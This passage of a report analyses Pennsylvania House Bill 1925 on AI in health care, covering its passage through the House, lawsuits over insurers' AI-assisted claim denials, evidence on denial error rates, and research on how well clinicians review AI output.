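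The PA Chamber opposed the bill throughout. After the committee vote, it welcomed "positive amendments" but still objected to separate AI rules for one industry and to duplicate reporting and penalties. It doesn't oppose every AI rule, and that same week it backed an amendment to a Senate bill on AI in advertising, partly because the amendment set out its own penalties, which the attorney general and district attorneys would enforce, instead of relying on the consumer protection law. A similar change to House Bill 1925 would address one of the Chamber's complaints, but not its objection to rules written only for health care.

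The Pennsylvania Dental Association (2026), which has about 4,700 members, wrote to Ciresi on April 29 after seeing a draft amendment. It was pleased that the draft made clear when the bill applied to dentistry. It argued that a small practice should not have to file the same kind of compliance statement as a hospital system, and believed the amended bill would help the Department of Health write suitable rules for each. The committee's version requires the same attestation from every facility, although the department could design a shorter form for small offices.

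The association's other requests went further than the committee did. It wanted the bill to:

- forbid the use of AI to deny dental claims, benefits or appeals, and leave decisions against patients to licensed dentists
- state that AI must not disadvantage vulnerable groups through misdiagnosis, denial of coverage or exclusion by an algorithm
- address the security of AI systems and data breaches

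None of these requests appears in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's committee text. In the first, dentists asked that AI be kept out of denials altogether. The committee text gives insurers more room by letting software recommend denials, subject to human review. The association's rule would be simpler to state but not necessarily easier to enforce, because an insurer could still use AI to choose which claims a dentist reviews and argue that the dentist made every denial.

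Many other groups took part in the hearing, but neither the House's announcement nor HAP's account makes clear whether they supported the bill or reports what they said about particular clauses. The Insurance Federation of Pennsylvania and Independence Blue Cross testified for insurers, and the national insurers' group AHIP and the Pittsburgh insurer Highmark Health sent written testimony. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, also sent written testimony. The telehealth group ATA Action, the Pennsylvania College of Emergency Physicians, and the Pennsylvania Association of Staff Nurses and Allied Professionals testified in person.

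The committee's rewrite of the bill would most benefit technology companies and device makers that sell AI, because it removed their direct duties and the requirement that customers describe their training data to the state. It would protect nurses and emergency physicians working in hospitals from punishment for disagreeing with an AI's output. It would lower the cap on insurers' fines and keep what they send regulators confidential, but it would also let the attorney general sue them.

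### Passage in the House

In the committee, all 14 Democrats and five of the 12 Republicans voted for the bill. Some supporters wondered whether it could slow medical progress, according to KYW Newsradio. Rep. Jason Ortitay, the committee's senior Republican, voted yes "to keep the process moving," on the understanding that members would keep working on the bill over the following month.

The House took up House Bill 1925 on September 29, nearly five months after the committee vote. It had then set the bill aside and made it available for action again on June 25. The Chamber expected a floor vote that week, but the House didn't hold one before the summer break. Neither the House nor the Senate held a voting session for two and a half months before September 28, the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported.

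The House first adopted amendment A04011 by 203-0. LegiScan lists the amendment without describing it, and The Chestnut Hill Local's report on the bill's passage doesn't mention it. All 59 members who opposed the bill on September 30 had supported the amendment a day earlier, so it probably corrected wording or eased the bill's demands instead of adding major new ones. The committee text had errors to correct, including a clause that protects reviewers who exercise "independent judging" and a confidentiality clause for insurers that refers to the wrong part of the chapter.

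In the debate before the final vote, Venkat argued that the public "does not trust that artificial intelligence is being deployed for its benefit." He said nothing in the bill would prevent innovation, and that it would help AI serve the public instead of "a small, powerful, and hyper-wealthy elite." His argument about trust is the stronger one for this bill. Disclosure and human review might give patients some reason to trust AI, but the bill does little about who profits from it, and the committee had removed the duties on the companies that sell it.

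Ortitay called the bill imperfect but a "solid first, balanced step" that the Senate could alter, and said that leaving AI in health care as it was would be unacceptable. In his view, patients' trust depends on knowing that "there is still a real person on the other end."

The opponents' reasons are less clear, because The Chestnut Hill Local's report quotes none of them. The Chamber's June letter, which every House member received, is the fullest public case for a no vote. Some of the 59 opponents may have had other reasons, such as the concern members raised in committee that regulation would slow medical advances.

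All 103 Democrats voted yes, which was enough to pass the bill without Republican votes. The 41 Republican yes votes mattered mainly as a signal to the Republican-majority Senate. They came from 41% of House Republicans, almost the same share as in committee, where five of 12 (42%) voted yes. Nearly five months of further work and a unanimously adopted amendment had not visibly changed the party's split. Most House Republicans still opposed the bill, though the vote can fairly be called bipartisan.

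### The Senate and the end of the session

The House passed the bill 359 days after it was introduced, which left the Senate 61 days before the two-year session legally expired on November 30. The Senate then took two weeks to refer the bill to a committee.

Pennsylvania's constitution requires each chamber to consider a bill on three different days before passing it. The Senate committee would have had to approve House Bill 1925 first. If senators had then changed it, as Ortitay expected they might, the House would have had to vote on their changes.

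Caruso, Huangpu and White (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session*, a Spotlight PA article, that lawmakers were already wrapping up by October 22. They wrote that the two chambers had failed to settle larger disputes despite interest from both parties, including disputes over taxes on slot-like "skill games," voter identification and data centers. The House had passed a wide range of data center bills that the Senate had not taken up, while the Senate had passed fewer of its own.

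There is no sign that the Senate committee voted on House Bill 1925 before lawmakers finished for the year in mid-November. The full Senate would still have had to consider the bill on three days, so final passage by then would have required an unusual rush.

This doesn't mean the Senate rejected the bill. If Senate Republicans had split as House Republicans did, it would have passed easily with Democratic votes. But the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the Senate floor, and a bill opposed by the state's main business group is not an obvious priority for the last few voting days. The official record would be the same whether senators lacked time or enthusiasm for the bill.

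LegiPlex's *Pennsylvania House Bill HB1925* lists a Senate bill, SB 1113, with the same title. The two bills' texts may differ, and LegiPlex lists SB 1113 alongside several bills that are only loosely related. Any Senate bill still unfinished when the session expired lapsed along with the House bills.

### Starting again in 2027

As of early December, neither Venkat nor any senator appears to have announced a plan to reintroduce the bill. A member of either chamber could do so once the new legislature begins work in January 2027. The bill would get a new number and go back to a committee, and the 144 votes from September would have no formal effect. Supporters would have to persuade newly elected members, and those who voted yes could change their minds.

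Sponsors could keep every compromise they reached in 2026 by reintroducing the version the House passed, printer's number 3963. Going back to the introduced text would restore the training data descriptions and public reports, but would probably revive the hospitals' objections about confidentiality. An option between the two is to keep the House version and restore only the short summary of what each tool does.

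Introducing matching bills in both chambers early in 2027 would let senators start work without waiting for another House vote. However, the committee text would take effect one year after becoming law. If a new bill kept that delay and the governor signed it in June 2027, hospitals and insurers would not have to comply until June 2028.

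## Has AI led insurers to deny care wrongly?

AI has very likely led insurers to deny care wrongly in some cases, but nobody has shown how often. Most large health insurers use AI, and patients have sued UnitedHealth and Cigna over software that they say led to wrongful denials. Court filings through September 2026 show no ruling on whether those claims are true. Many denials are overturned on appeal, but the appeal figures don't show whether AI makes wrong denials more common.

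### How many insurers use AI

The best data come from a 2025 survey by insurance regulators in 16 states, including Pennsylvania, whose insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, led it. Humphreys (2025) reported in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that 86 of 93 health insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. The regulators' national association, NAIC (2025), reported that 84% already used it.

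Insurers also use AI for marketing and fraud detection, so these totals are weak evidence about denials. In the survey, AI use was 70% for "utilization/severity/quality management," the area closest to utilization review as a whole, and 29% for prior authorization. These percentages are only a rough guide because it is unclear from Humphreys's summary whether they count insurers or AI models.

The counts for prior authorization are more useful. They include insurers that were only planning or exploring a use:

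| Type of coverage | Insurers selling it | AI for approvals | AI for denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employers | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Larger employers | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Students | 18 | 14 | 2 |

Among insurers selling individual coverage, 68% reported an interest in using AI for approvals and 12% for denials. The figures are self-reported, but regulators collected them under their legal power to examine insurers, which gave companies a reason to answer truthfully.

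In the survey, 63 insurers said they tested their AI's results for bias, and 21 said they did not. Twenty-five said they did not audit their models, so they have little basis for claiming that those models rarely make mistakes.

Newer figures are scarce. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for state lawmakers, still relied on the 2025 survey.

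### Predictions and matching rules

The survey's broad definition of AI included generalized linear models, a long-established statistical method that can make predictions from factors such as a patient's age and diagnosis. In the debate over denials, people also use "AI" for software that only compares items on a list, without predicting anything.

A predictive model uses data on earlier patients to estimate something about a new patient, such as how many days of nursing home care she will need. Its estimates can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for a particular patient.

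A matching rule is much simpler. Suppose an insurer pays for a vitamin D test if the patient has osteoporosis, but not if the only diagnosis is fatigue. The software checks the codes on the bill against a list of covered diagnoses and flags the test for fatigue as not covered. Anyone with access to the list can see why it was flagged. The rule can still cause a wrong denial if the list omits a good reason for the test or the doctor's office enters the wrong code.

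UnitedHealth's nH Predict is a predictive model, while Cigna's PxDx appears to be a matching rule. House Bill 1925's rules for insurers would probably cover both.

### The suit over nH Predict

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built nH Predict to estimate how much care people will need after a hospital stay. The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts the number of days of care, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the health insurance industry's practices.

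The plaintiffs are former members, or the estates of former members, of UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. One member, Gene Lokken, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. By Potter's account, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relied on the software's prediction over the judgment of patients' own doctors. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, plaintiffs say they had to pay costs of up to $70,000.

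A central question is how free UnitedHealth's employees were to disagree with the software. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who didn't follow the model.

For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. A goal that applied to every patient would leave employees almost no discretion. If it applied to an average across hundreds of patients, an employee could allow one patient two extra weeks, but would then face pressure to shorten other stays.

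UnitedHealth says its medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions. Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reported that the company describes nH Predict as a guide that helps it tell providers and families what care a patient may need. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the main allegations but accepts that Lokken's medical records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. The dispute is therefore over why UnitedHealthcare stopped paying and whether it was entitled to.

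In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, and excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process (DLA Piper, 2025). The plaintiffs argue that their plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. They might win by proving that software made the decisions instead, even if its predictions were accurate, so a verdict for them would not necessarily show how often nH Predict was wrong.

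In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs at least some of the documents they wanted in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The most useful records would show how often employees approved longer stays than the software predicted, and what happened to employees who did so regularly.

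The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial, and the court has since extended at least one deadline that falls before then. As of September, the court had not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, listed no ruling on the truth of the allegations as of September 18. Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

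### The suit over PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," is software that checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay. According to Potter, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors denied flagged claims in batches, at about one a second. The suit, filed in California in July 2023, alleges that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

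If that is true, the main failure was in the human review. A simple rule can be a reasonable way to pick out claims that need a closer look, but the plaintiffs allege that nobody looked at those claims more closely.

Cigna called the suit baseless. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that, according to the company, only a small subset of services goes through PxDx and, based on its research, the insurance claims in the original complaint had not been processed that way. Judge Dale Drozd later accepted a version of this defense. After Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, he found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung,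 for whom the case is named. Her experience shows how hard it is for patients to prove that a particular program denied their claims, because the insurer holds the records.

On March 30, 2025, Drozd dismissed the six named plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, but allowed them to amend those claims. He let some of the suit's other claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

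Only two named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, remained after the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on August 12. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August 24, which also recorded an agreement to share depositions with a Connecticut class action over PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in April, gave the two sides until late February 2027 to argue over class certification, so a decision before then is unlikely.

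### The Senate investigation

In October 2024 the Democratic staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. From the companies' data and internal documents, the staff found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care, which includes nursing homes and rehabilitation hospitals, in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The benefits consultancy NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* summarized the report as finding that growing use of AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials.

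These numbers came from the insurers, so they are stronger evidence of an increase in denials than the lawsuits are. They are weaker evidence that AI caused the increase. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since insurers were automating more of their reviews during those years, but the pandemic also made 2020 an unusual year for hospitals and nursing homes.

A higher denial rate also doesn't prove a higher error rate. At the rates in the report, an insurer with 1,000 requests a year would have gone from 109 denials to 227. The insurer may have become better at finding unnecessary requests, or the 118 additional patients may have needed the care and had to pay for it themselves, appeal or go without. Only a review of the patients' files could show which happened.

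### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The most quoted number in this debate is a 90% "error rate" for nH Predict. Potter explained that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the suit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Pennsylvania House Democrats cited the plaintiffs' allegation of a 90% error rate for some denials when they announced the results of the December 2025 hearing on House Bill 1925.

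Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 20 of them, or 0.2%, and win 18 of the appeals, or 90%. If every reversal corrects an error and the two failed appeals were rightly denied, the overall error rate depends almost entirely on the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed:

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate for all denials |
|---|---|---|
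| 0% | 18 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 517 | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5,008 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90.0% |

Appeals alone cannot show which row is correct. The true error rate is probably below the reversal rate, because patients are more likely to appeal when they have a good case and a doctor willing to help. Some reversals also happen because the doctor sends a record missing from the original request, so the insurer's first denial wasn't necessarily wrong.

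However, patients who don't appeal may still think the insurer was wrong. A patient who needs a nursing home bed tomorrow, for example, may not be able to wait for an appeal to be decided. In *Model act on insurer's use of AI*, a presentation for the AMA, Carroll (2025) cited a survey in which only 20% of physicians said they always appeal. Their reasons for not appealing included low expectations of success, a lack of resources and the urgency of the patient's care.

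National figures for Medicare Advantage cover many more appeals. In 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests, according to Potter. Carroll cited an analysis by the health research group KFF, which found that patients or providers appealed 11.7% of denials and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. That works out to about 306,000 reversals, or 9.6% of all denials. Nobody appealed about 2.8 million of the denials, so these figures don't show how many of those were wrong.

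A random sample avoids much of this problem because it includes denials that nobody challenged. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of a sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. Of the denied prior authorization requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. This is a much better estimate of the overall error rate than 82% or 90%, although the data are old and the review did not compare decisions made with and without AI.

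Even 13% would be a serious problem, because if that rate had still applied in 2023, insurers would have wrongly denied about 416,000 requests. Wrong denials can also do lasting damage. In another KFF survey that Carroll cited, 26% of patients who had a denial reported significant delays in treatment and 24% a decline in their health. These figures are self-reported and don't separate wrong denials from correct ones.

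To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar requests reviewed with and without it, looking at the number of wrong denials as well as the error rate. Suppose reviewers without AI deny 1,000 requests, and 13% of those denials are wrong. With AI, they deny 2,000, and 9% are wrong. The error rate has fallen, but the number of wrong denials has risen from 130 to 180.

### What Pennsylvania's records show

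Pennsylvania has little public evidence on this question. The attorney general's office opened 3,404 health care complaints in 2024, but that total is not a count of AI cases. Philly Daily reported that complaints that AI denied a claim are difficult to investigate. Other patients may complain about a denial without suspecting that software recommended it.

The 259 reversals in the Insurance Department's external reviews are better evidence of wrong denials, though not of AI's role in them. The department could learn more by asking insurers to report whether AI had recommended each denial sent to external review. If reviewers reversed 70% of the denials AI had recommended and 40% of the others, the department would have a reason to investigate. The difference wouldn't prove that AI was at fault, because insurers might use it for different kinds of requests, but it would be more informative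 than a count of complaints.

### The insurers' reply

Highmark, Independence Blue Cross, the Insurance Federation of Pennsylvania and AHIP argue that AI speeds up approvals and that clinicians make clinical denials. Philly Daily reported that Humphreys gave a similar account at the hearing, saying that insurers use AI to speed up approvals and are expected to have a professional review any claim recommended for denial.

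The survey supports the first part of this reply, since nearly six times as many insurers in the individual market reported interest in using AI for approvals as for denials. But nine insurers in that market reported interest in using it for denials.

There is less evidence on how much faster approvals will become. In August 2025 insurers told state regulators that new data standards and AI should help them give 80% of approvals for complete requests within a few minutes in 2027, up from about 20%, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). This forecast comes from the insurers themselves and covers only approvals of complete requests, so an insurer could meet it without making its denials more accurate.

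Pennsylvania's Act 146 already requires a licensed reviewer, which supports the claim that clinicians make the denials. But the requirement does not show that every insurer complies, or that the reviewer does more than sign. The plaintiffs suing Cigna accept that doctors signed the denials but object to how little time the doctors spent on them. Likewise, a UnitedHealth medical director could make the final decision in every case even if managers pressed staff to keep to the software's predictions.

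Better evidence would come from insurers' own records of their reviews and from having a second doctor check a sample of denials. State regulators may get closer to such evidence through a pilot program planned for 2026, which would examine how ten insurers use AI. Industry groups heavily criticized the project, according to *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025). Patients might not see the results for individual insurers, since regulators kept each company's answers to the 2025 survey confidential.

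## Would disclosure and human review protect patients?

Human review would probably protect patients more than disclosure would, but House Bill 1925 leaves out several details that make review work. In most experiments, clinicians with AI do better than clinicians without it, but they accept many of its mistakes, and on some tasks they do worse than the AI alone. Telling patients about AI slightly lowers their trust, and little evidence suggests that a general notice helps them avoid a bad decision.

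### Is a doctor with AI better than either one alone?

Venkat has testified that a human decision maker working with AI gives the most accurate results. For that to be true, a doctor working with AI must be more accurate than either the doctor or the AI alone.

There is good evidence that AI can outperform doctors. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists with AI caught 81% of cancers at screening, compared with 74% without it. False alarms were about equally common, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. So patients did better with AI even though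 most mammograms got less human review than in standard screening.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes in the background and warned them about likely mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But their patients did not report clearly better recoveries. The tool used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI helped conduct the study.

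Neither trial tested the AI alone, so neither supports the other half of Venkat's claim. The broadest evidence on that half comes from an older paper, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, including medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

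Results varied around the average depending on how good people were at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. People who were good at the task could tell when to ignore the AI, but those who were bad at it overruled good advice.

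Physicians using AI sometimes do worse at diagnosis than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Physicians have done better with tools designed to work with them. In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*), 70 clinicians scored 82% to 85% with a customized chatbot and 75% without it.

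The models in these trials are now out of date. As AI improves, it will outperform doctors on more tasks. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, human review will then improve accuracy less, or even reduce it.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

A Microsoft study that *Science* published in October 2026 found the widest recent gap between AI and doctors. Older medical AI usually processes all of a patient's information at once. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, starts with very little and selects questions, physical exam checks and tests to get more, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

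*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes one language model playing a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and the second chooses tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. A separate program, the "Gatekeeper," holds the case file and reveals only what the panel asks for.

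In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. An ordinary model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported these results from the *Science* paper:

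| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second set, of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The two figures for physicians address an objection to the 2025 version, which barred its 21 generalist physicians from looking anything up. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argued in *AI vs doctors* that this took away core resources of modern medicine, along with help from colleagues. The restriction did hurt the doctors, but reference materials raised physicians' scores by only 14 points, which left a gap of 47.

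The comparison is still unfair to doctors in other ways. MAI-DxO was compared with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and a generalist would normally refer a baffling case to a specialist. In the 2025 version, the physicians also typed their questions into a chat window and spent an average of about 12 minutes on each case.

Simulated cases leave out much of what makes medicine difficult:

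- Every patient in the journal's cases was seriously ill, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person.
- The Gatekeeper answers clearly and never forgets a symptom. It also invents plausible results for tests that the original case did not mention.
- Nobody suffers from a test. A real doctor has to consider pain, danger and delay as well as the price.
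- The score depends on naming the disease, which is only the beginning of treating it.

The emergency cases partly address the concern that the system is good only at rare diseases, but they don't show what would happen to patients. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO, but the company has given no start date.

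Another 2026 paper in *Science* came closer to real practice. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI model against doctors, as reported in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). One experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients. But the task was to give a second opinion, not to make real-time decisions or manage a patient, as Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

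The Microsoft figures do not test Venkat's claim directly, because no physician in the comparison worked with MAI-DxO, but they do show how hard it would be for a reviewer to help. Suppose a doctor checks the AI's answers in 100 of the very hard cases, where it is right in 83 and wrong in 17. If she wrongly rejects eight of the right answers, she has to correct at least nine of the wrong ones for the pair to do better than the AI alone. A doctor who solves 36% of these cases alone probably can't correct that many, though she could probably improve on the AI's results in a task where she is right 95% of the time and the AI 80%.

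### How often is the AI wrong?

Venkat has said that current AI systems "can be wrong up to 20% of the time." The quotation appears in AllMind AI's *Pennsylvania bill would set standards for AI use in doctors' offices*, a machine-written summary for investors of a news story. The summary names no study, tool or medical task, so the figure can't be checked.

The number is plausible for some tasks. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the very hard cases and 20% of the emergency cases. But Venkat can't have been citing those results, because the summary dates from before the House committee approved the bill in May 2026.

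The error rate of medical AI varies by task. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses early on, when a doctor still has to decide what to rule out. A hospital that knew only the first result might rely too heavily on a model early in a diagnosis.

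An AI's error rate also means little without the doctors' rate for comparison. MAI-DxO was wrong on 20% of the emergency cases, while physicians were wrong on 53%. The AI's error rate is a good reason to check its recommendations, but it doesn't show that the person checking will do better.

### When doctors follow bad advice

Human review is most valuable when the AI is wrong, but experiments on its errors have been the most discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with a chatbot's advice. Some physicians received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output, and were free to ignore the advice.

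When Pennsylvania House Democrats announced the bill, Rep. Bridget Kosierowski, a nurse and co-sponsor, said that AI makes experienced doctors and nurses even more necessary because they can judge its accuracy. Experience does help, but it doesn't make clinicians reliable at catching AI errors. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

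House Bill 1925 lets a hospital leave the AI disclaimer off a message about a patient's health if a human provider has read, reviewed and approved it. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging*, asked 20 primary care physicians to answer patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Under the bill's exception, a hospital could have sent those messages without a disclaimer.

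These were simulations, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. But in a real clinic they also have less time and are not being tested, which could make them less careful.

### Does relying on AI weaken doctors' skills?

A reviewer can catch the AI's mistakes only if she can still do the task herself. Kramer (2026) reports in *AI threatens to remove the humanity from healthcare, according to doctor* that Venkat fears growing dependence on AI could make clinicians' training and knowledge obsolete.

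The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined only procedures that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

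A fall of six percentage points is large, since each missed growth could become a cancer. But the study wasn't randomized, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second and worked faster. It also covered 19 experienced doctors over a few months, so it can't show whether the loss lasts or whether doctors who train with AI ever gain the skill.

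A loss of skill matters for human review even if the AI is always available, because the law would be relying on the doctor's skill when the software fails. The loss may hardly matter for tasks on which AI is far better than people, just as a driver who always has navigation doesn't need to remember the route.

The committee text does not require facilities or insurers to protect that skill. They could protect it cheaply by having clinicians handle a share of cases without AI. If a radiologist read one scan in 20 unaided, the hospital could also compare her results with and without the software, giving it useful evidence for its quarterly review.

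### How a reviewer starts to approve everything

Venkat told Kramer that the human is already, or is close to being, "basically just a perfunctory step in this process." Even a diligent and honest reviewer at an insurer can end up in that role.

Suppose software proposes 50 denials a day and 45 of them are correct. The reviewer studies the first files closely and usually agrees. Agreeing is also quicker, and if she wrongly agrees, she may never find out, because few patients appeal. After a few weeks, she expects each denial to be right and reads the file for confirmation, which makes her more likely to miss the five wrong denials each day.

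People are bad at this kind of work even when they try hard. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. More accurate software could therefore make a reviewer worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

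A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may harm the patient, but the bill requires an insurer's reviewer to step in only before a denial, so her disagreement can only give a patient more coverage. Her mistakes may cost the insurer money and eventually raise premiums, but they won't deny anyone care that the software would have approved. Human review of denials can therefore protect patients even when the reviewer is less accurate than the software, as long as she sometimes disagrees with it and the review doesn't delay care.

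### Which designs keep reviewers alert?

The best-tested idea is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong, so the method made them more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Everett and colleagues also tested the order and found no clear difference between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who gave their own first.

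A German screening program shows how the method can work. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, studied software with a feature that warned radiologists only after they had marked a suspicious mammogram as normal. Among roughly 261,000 women whose radiologists used the software, those warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses that radiologists had initially missed.

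Delay may help as well. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals with AI's help. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some had to request it. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants least liked the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an insurer that lets its reviewers choose their own software may end up with a less effective design. A minimum review time is a cruder version of the same idea, because reviewers can spend the time on something else.

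Audits of how often each reviewer disagrees with the software can't distinguish careless review from accurate software, since both produce high agreement. Planting known errors avoids this problem. Airport security agencies do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. An insurer could add 40 wrong denials to a reviewer's monthly files and remove them before any letters went out. If she caught only six, the insurer would know that her review was not protecting patients, however well she documented it.

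| Safeguard | Does the committee text require it? |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's output | No |
| A minimum review time | No |
| Audits of how often reviewers disagree | Not expressly, though the quarterly review of "performance, use and outcomes" could include them |
| Tests with planted errors | No |
| Documented review of the patient's records | Yes for insurers and for Medicaid and CHIP plans, no for hospitals |
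| Protection for people who reject the AI's advice | Yes |

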